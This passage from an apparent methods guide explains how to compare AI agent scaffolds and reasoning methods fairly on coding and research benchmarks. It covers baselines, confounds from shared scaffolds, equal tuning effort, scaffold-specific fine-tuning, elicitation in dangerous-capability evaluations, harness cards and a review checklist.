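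A minimal scaffold can be a strong baseline. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% with mini-SWE-agent on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard in September 2026. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with three fuller scaffolds on 58 chains of coding tasks, and none of the three raised the pass rate of any of the four models. With one attempt per chain, the experiment could have missed a gain of several points, but it gives no reason to consider mini-SWE-agent a weak baseline.

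In a fixed pipeline, the model doesn't choose which steps to take. Agentless, which Xia, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, always located the faulty code, wrote candidate patches and then tested them. It was a useful baseline when agents often lost track of the task, because an agent that couldn't beat it gained nothing from choosing its own steps. Models now handle long loops much better, so beating a pipeline from 2024 proves little. A current pipeline is still worth running if the new method is supposed to do better because it chooses its own steps.

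Another option is to put the new method inside the rival's scaffold and compare it with the unmodified rival, so that both benefit from everything the rival's engineers built. Thangarajah and colleagues found a way to do this even with closed products. Their program sits between a coding product and its model provider and translates the traffic, so another model can answer while the product stays unmodified. They used it to add a planning turn to Claude Code and OpenCode. The model first wrote a plan of up to eight steps without touching the code, then received the plan with an instruction to follow it.

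For two open models on SWE-bench Verified, the planning turn raised the pass rate by 2.4 and 2.0 points in Claude Code and by 2.2 and 1.8 points in OpenCode. All four changes are gains, but each is small enough to be noise. The planning phase was also in addition to the 100 turns allowed for the repair. Both products already have planning features, so the experiment measures the value of an extra plan rather than of planning itself.

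The last kind of baseline is each system at its best, with the model, tools and settings its developers recommend. A buyer needs this comparison, but it can't show why one system scores higher. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the limits of current capability, and a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. It warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks hill-climbing, which means repeatedly adjusting the scaffold to raise its score on the benchmark.

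| Question | Systems to run | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method help in this scaffold? | Plain loop and new method in the same scaffold, plus retries or voting at the same budget | A gain in that scaffold |
| Will it help in other people's agents? | Plain loop and new method in a minimal scaffold, the rival's scaffold and the method's own | A gain across the scaffolds tested |
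| Is it better than the rival's method? | Both methods in both original scaffolds | A ranking of the methods, if the same one wins in both |
| Which product should a buyer choose? | Each product at its best, on the buyer's kind of task and budget | A choice between products |
| Could the model do something dangerous? | Several strong scaffolds, each tuned as far as time allows | A lower limit on what the model can do |

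A team that can test only two systems should usually run the plain loop and the new method, both in the strongest scaffold it can modify. Gains are harder to get in a strong scaffold, but they are closer to what users of good agents can expect.

### How a shared scaffold can mislead

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Kapoor and colleagues built a generalist scaffold that used the same tools and prompts on several benchmarks, then compared it with scaffolds that were each specialised for one benchmark. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on a small subset of SWE-bench. The generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

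The leaderboard for that subset, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, gives the scores and costs, and Zhang and colleagues identify the scaffolds for these models. SWE-Agent, the specialised scaffold, has its own interface for editing code. Each score comes from one run on 50 tasks, and the total cost is in brackets.

| Model | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist | Cost per solved task, SWE-Agent | Cost per solved task, Generalist |
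|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 ($506) | 34 ($128) | $14.88 | $7.54 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 46 ($163) | 12 ($58) | $7.08 | $9.60 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54 ($259) | 6 ($87) | $9.60 | $29.01 |

Suppose a researcher had added a new planning method to SWE-Agent and compared it with a plain loop in the generalist scaffold. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method could have scored 34 points higher even if it contributed nothing. That gap, 17 tasks out of 50, is too large to be noise, but some of it may come from the generalist's smaller budget, since its runs cost only a quarter as much. The cost figures ignore discounts for cached input, so the real difference in spending may be smaller.

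Using the generalist for both methods would remove this confounding. But with o4-mini, the generalist solves three of 50 tasks, so a good method could easily look useless because another part of the scaffold keeps failing. A shared scaffold should therefore do reasonably well with the chosen model before anyone tests a method in it.

A shared scaffold can also contain its own reasoning method. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the prompts of two tools that evaluators use. One prompt is about 200 words long and only specifies the output format. The other, from the smolagents library that HAL's generalist agent runs on, is about 2,000 words long and includes worked examples, a procedure for listing facts and making a plan, and a replanning step. A new planning method tested with the longer prompt would have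 to improve on the planning already in that prompt. Evaluators should read the shared prompt and remove any instructions that serve the same purpose as the new method.

The way a scaffold reads the model's output also affects results. Zhu and colleagues point out that a strict parser treats a tool request with one stray comma as a failure, while a lenient parser recovers it. A strict parser will cause more failures for a method that makes many tool requests. Kapoor and colleagues found conflicting instructions in AssistantBench, a web research benchmark. The benchmark's instructions were to return nothing if the agent couldn't find the answer, but the scaffold's were to reply with a failure marker. Some models then returned an explanation, which counted as a wrong answer.

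### CORE-Bench and the change of scaffold

HAL's standard scaffold for CORE-Bench was CORE-Agent, whose prompts direct the model towards reproducing research papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, and it scored 78%. The HAL team checked his results, corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one impossible task, which raised the score to 95%. The team announced the outcome in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The change of scaffold accounted for 36 of the 53 points gained, and the corrections accounted for the other 17.

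The shared scaffold had also put the models in a misleading order. In CORE-Agent, the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51%, nine points more than Opus 4.5. In Claude Code, Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower than it had in CORE-Agent, which puts it far behind Opus 4.5. The HAL team didn't know why, but suggested that the 4.5 models might be better tuned for Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

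Follow-up work makes the 36-point gap look less permanent. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected 15 faulty tasks, dealt with shortcuts in 20 and added ten new tasks. The table gives pass rates on the revised benchmark, which has 39 tasks. The vendor's scaffold is Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for GPT-5.4.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Vendor's scaffold |
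|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 94.9 |

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code now leads CORE-Agent by less than 8 points, or three tasks, so faulty tasks may have caused part of the original gap. CORE-Agent has both the highest score in the table, with Opus 4.6, and the lowest, with GPT-5.4. Reasoning settings also vary between scaffolds, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex, and its scores in the two differ by 44 points.

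GPT-5.4 may have done so badly in CORE-Agent because it often read answers off images of the papers' figures. According to the logs, it did this in 56% of its runs there and 1% of its Codex runs. Across all the models, agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that abandoned the original code and rewrote it. Agents used direct fixes 82% of the time in Codex but only 49% of the time in CORE-Agent. A study of reasoning methods in CORE-Agent would have had to account for these differences before it could measure reasoning.

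Equal totals can also hide different results. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two scaffolds disagreed on 12 tasks, so each solved six that the other failed. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. The number alone doesn't prove it. If every task had the same 82% chance of success in either scaffold, chance would produce

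2 × 0.82 × 0.18 × 39 ≈ 11.5 disagreements

The reasons for failure are better evidence. CORE-Agent computed the wrong quantity in 14 of its 26 failures across the three models. None of OpenCode's 20 failures were of that kind. In eight, it ran out of time repeating unsuccessful fixes, and in six it couldn't install the required software. Even this comparison partly reflects one model, because 19 of CORE-Agent's failures occurred with GPT-5.4. Rerunning both scaffolds with Opus 4.5 would show whether each keeps solving the same six tasks.

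### What equal effort means

Carlini's result came from someone trying harder with a different scaffold. Unequal effort can also affect comparisons within a research team, whose members may know their own method well, fix it whenever it fails, and run the rival with default settings. Equal effort means giving each system the same tuning time and development tasks, freezing all settings, and then testing on tasks that nobody used for tuning.

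Tuning time matters partly because the same building procedure can produce better or worse scaffolds by chance. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built scaffolds that raised the average score of a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, by 27.5 points. Repeated runs of the same procedure had a standard deviation of 3.6 points on average, but in one setting runs differed by as much as 20 points. Rules written for a particular benchmark caused the largest differences, because one mistake in such a rule could affect hundreds of questions.

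Keeping the best of several builds can bias a comparison. If scores vary between builds with a standard deviation of 3.6 points and follow a normal distribution, the best of ten builds will score about 5.5 points above average, and the best of three about 3 points above. A team that keeps the best of ten versions of its own method but builds the baseline once therefore gains about 5.5 points from selection. *AI4AI at Test-Time* recommends building two or three scaffolds and choosing between them on validation tasks. When comparing two systems, researchers should build both the same number of times.

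Hours are an imperfect measure of effort, because a method with twenty settings takes longer to tune than one with two. A sensible approach is to cap both the hours and the number of configurations, then report how much of each the team used for each system. The team can also ask a competing system's developers to check its configuration before the test. Nobody can match the months a vendor has spent on its product, so the equal-effort rule can cover only the work of adapting each system to the benchmark.

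Held-out tasks are necessary because tuning always slightly overfits the tuning tasks. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) compared two automatic methods for improving a scaffold on five benchmarks. On every benchmark, both methods did worse on held-out tasks than on tuning tasks. Their ranking didn't change, because both had the same access to the tuning tasks. Scoring only one method on tuning tasks would have given it an unfair advantage.

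Tuning can also fit a scaffold to one particular model. When the researchers moved a tuned scaffold to a more verbose model, the scaffold returned no output on 65 to 99 of 372 tasks, depending on the reasoning setting. It added all of its notes to every prompt with no length limit, which had caused no trouble with the terser original model. An evaluator who changes the model after tuning should retune every system or report that none was retuned.

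Sometimes the test tasks leak into the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues found that an agent in the official code for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real benchmark tasks among its worked examples. They discovered this only after paying for the evaluation, and excluded the agent. Repair tasks from the same software project can also contain a lot of information about one another, so it is better to split development and test tasks by project than at random.

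Freezing the settings means recording the code version, prompts, model version and limits before anyone sees a test result. If a fault turns up during the test, the team should look for it in every system, repair it wherever it occurs and rerun all the affected tasks, because inspecting only the new method's failures gives that method extra tuning.

### Models trained in one scaffold

Giving each system equal effort during an evaluation can't correct for differences in how the models were trained. Developers often fine-tune open models on records of successful runs from a single scaffold, usually OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues tested such models in other scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives pass rates for two of these models and their base models.

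| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 25.2 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 29.0 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 |

The Nebius model scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. Before training, the original model already scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent. Training added 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, so about 18 points of the gap come from gains that didn't transfer.

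The SWE-Lego model has an even larger gap of 44 points between OpenHands and OpenCode, because OpenCode couldn't parse its tool requests. But training raised the model's score by almost 30 points in mini-SWE-agent, more than in OpenHands. This doesn't fit well with Thangarajah and colleagues' view that much of the loss between scaffolds comes from planning habits learned in training. Most of their OpenHands scores are also published figures rather than results from their own runs, so other settings may differ.

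The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three ways a model can become tied to its training scaffold. It may depend on one format for tool requests, one arrangement of the conversation history, or the scaffold's cues for when to reflect and when to stop. Dependence on these cues is the most serious problem for a study of reasoning methods. A model that has learned to reflect only when reminded may do badly in a plain loop, and a method that supplies the reminder will then seem to improve its reasoning.

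Not all training has this effect. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compared two 30-billion-parameter models in an unfamiliar scaffold. A model fine-tuned on recorded runs produced a valid submission 17.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for one trained with the paper's own method. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its personal-assistant model solved 73.9% of tasks at least once in three attempts in a scaffold called ZeroClaw, compared with 59.6% in a ReAct-style one.

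Some developers train the model and the scaffold together. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), removing the tools and other additions that had developed alongside a model lowered its pass rate by up to 7.7 points. Such a pair is best tested as a complete system. To compare reasoning methods, it is safer to use, or at least include, a general-purpose model that works properly in all the scaffolds. If the model is fine-tuned, running its original version in the same scaffolds shows how much of any performance gap comes from the fine-tuning.

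### Safety evaluation

A weak baseline makes a new method look too good. In safety evaluation, a weak scaffold can make a dangerous model look harmless. Elicitation is the effort to get a system's best performance out of it. If elicitation is poor, a model might fail tests it could have passed, and its developer might then release it without safeguards. Suppose a developer required extra safeguards for any model that solved half of a set of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have required them based on its SWE-bench subset results with SWE-Agent, but not based on its results with the generalist.

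METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, citing a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A scaffold that held the model back would have lowered this estimate.

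METR's default scaffolds are simple and not tuned for particular vendors' models, so critics suspected that commercial products would do much better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which one copy of the model advises, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

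METR resampled the results many times to see how often one scaffold beat another. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but this wasn't an equivalence test, so it doesn't show that the scaffolds perform equally well.

The checks behind this result are a good example of equal effort. METR gave each model the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Claude Code's score still seemed to be rising near the limit, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. METR also read the logs of tasks on which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them.

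Some imbalances remained. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR's side had the advantage of using the better of the two scaffolds for each model. On the other hand, the search for faults concentrated on tasks where Claude Code and Codex had done badly, which could only help those products. Both products are also designed to work with a user present, and GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help even though there was no user.

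METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might suit Codex better, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A factor of two is a large margin for a safety judgement. It would raise GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 5 hours 24 minutes, though that would still fall within METR's published range.

METR's result also may not apply to other tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that on harder questions, the gap between scaffolds was larger for more capable Anthropic models, so better models won't necessarily make elicitation easier. The study recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which is an inexpensive way to check whether a result depends on the first. It predicted that planning before acting would help on tasks with files, but this was true in only one of ten cases, which shows how hard it is to guess the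 best scaffold in advance.

A safety evaluator should try several strong scaffolds and report the best result along with all the others. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores will slightly exaggerate the model's ability, but this error is usually less dangerous than missing an ability. The evaluator should put in as much effort as possible, and equal effort matters only when the evaluation also compares models. If the model fails in every scaffold, that result applies only to the scaffolds tried.

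### What to publish

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark submission include a harness card, a seven-part description of the scaffold. They filled one in for the fullest scaffold in their experiment.

| Part | What to disclose | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Test machine, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Tool list, descriptions, error messages | Only relevant tools, short descriptions, structured errors |
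| Context | Size limit, compression, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five retrieved steps |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping, retries, delegation | Three tries after an error, return to an earlier state |
| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs, ten saved states |
| Verification | Parsing, self-checks, tests | Self-checks, output validation, detection of anomalies |
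| Governance | Permissions and human approval | A list of permitted tools |

The card would show most of the differences that confound comparisons, but it has no field for the experiment's output cap, which may have lowered the scores and appears only in a separate list of model settings. Studies of reasoning methods should add the output cap, a description of the reasoning method and a record of the tuning effort for each system to the card.

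The card should also list the model's provider. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, a model developer, reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice. Run dates can help readers identify such changes.

Researchers should report the budget limits and the amounts each system used, in tokens and money. They should also publish the result of every rerun, with pass or fail for each task, so that others can do paired tests. Full logs are the most valuable thing to publish, because readers can search them for faults the researchers didn't think of. HAL encrypts the logs it publishes, which presumably makes answers less likely to end up in training data. Vats and Golev published their configurations and raw trial data. They also suggest counting turns in which an agent neither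 edits a file nor runs a new command, because anyone supervising the agent has to wait through them.

### One mandatory scaffold or disclosure alone

Zhu and colleagues argue that comparisons between models need a unified framework for the scaffold and test environment. They compare it to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers compare two wings under identical conditions even though it doesn't reproduce real flight. Product developers could still build whatever scaffolds they like, and the standard could change over time through numbered versions. Readers can learn from a card that two scaffolds differ, but not how many points the difference adds to or takes from a score.

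Zhang and colleagues accept a locked scaffold as one valid approach but don't want it to be the only one. Any standard scaffold contains design choices that suit some models better than others, and a mandatory one would hide improvements that come from better scaffolds. The clearest example of this risk is CORE-Agent, which HAL chose to make the comparison between models fair. With that scaffold, Opus 4.5 ranked below Opus 4.1. The HAL team had assumed that models and scaffolds were largely independent, but is now considering scaffolds that suit particular models.

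Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone has a different weakness. Researchers could try many scaffolds, report the one that favours their method and describe it accurately on the card, but the comparison would still be biased.

A mandatory scaffold would work less well for comparing reasoning methods than for comparing models, because the scaffold may already contain a reasoning method or lack something the new one needs. A better rule would require researchers to run both a plain loop and the new method in one public reference scaffold, let them add any other scaffolds they choose, and require a card for each scaffold. The reference result would be comparable across papers, and the additional results would show whether it depends on the scaffold. The rule would add at most two runs, which is a reasonable requirement for a paper that claims an improvement in reasoning.

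### A checklist for designing or reviewing a comparison

Designers can work through these steps in order, and reviewers can check whether a paper reports each one.

1. State the question: the effect of a method, the choice of a product or the limit of a model's ability.
2. Define the method, including every part it needs to run, and decide how to classify planning tools and subagents.
3. Choose the baselines for that question. Include a plain loop in the same scaffold, and retries or voting at the same budget.
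4. Check that the model works properly in every scaffold, and find out whether anyone trained it in one of them.
5. Equalise the budget, tools, context rules, output cap, test machine and access to published answers, unless the comparison is between complete products.
6. Send a known correct solution through each adapter, and read the prompts for a few tasks.
7. Divide the tasks into development and test sets, with related tasks on the same side.
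8. Give each system the same tuning time and number of configurations, and record what was tried.
9. Run a pilot to measure noise, then set the number of tasks and reruns, the smallest difference that matters and the main statistical test.
10. Freeze the code, prompts, model version and settings.
11. Run the test, and look for faults equally hard in every system's logs.
12. Repeat the main comparison in at least one other scaffold, or limit the claim to the scaffold tested.
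13. Publish the cards, budgets, logs and results of every run, including the unfavourable ones.
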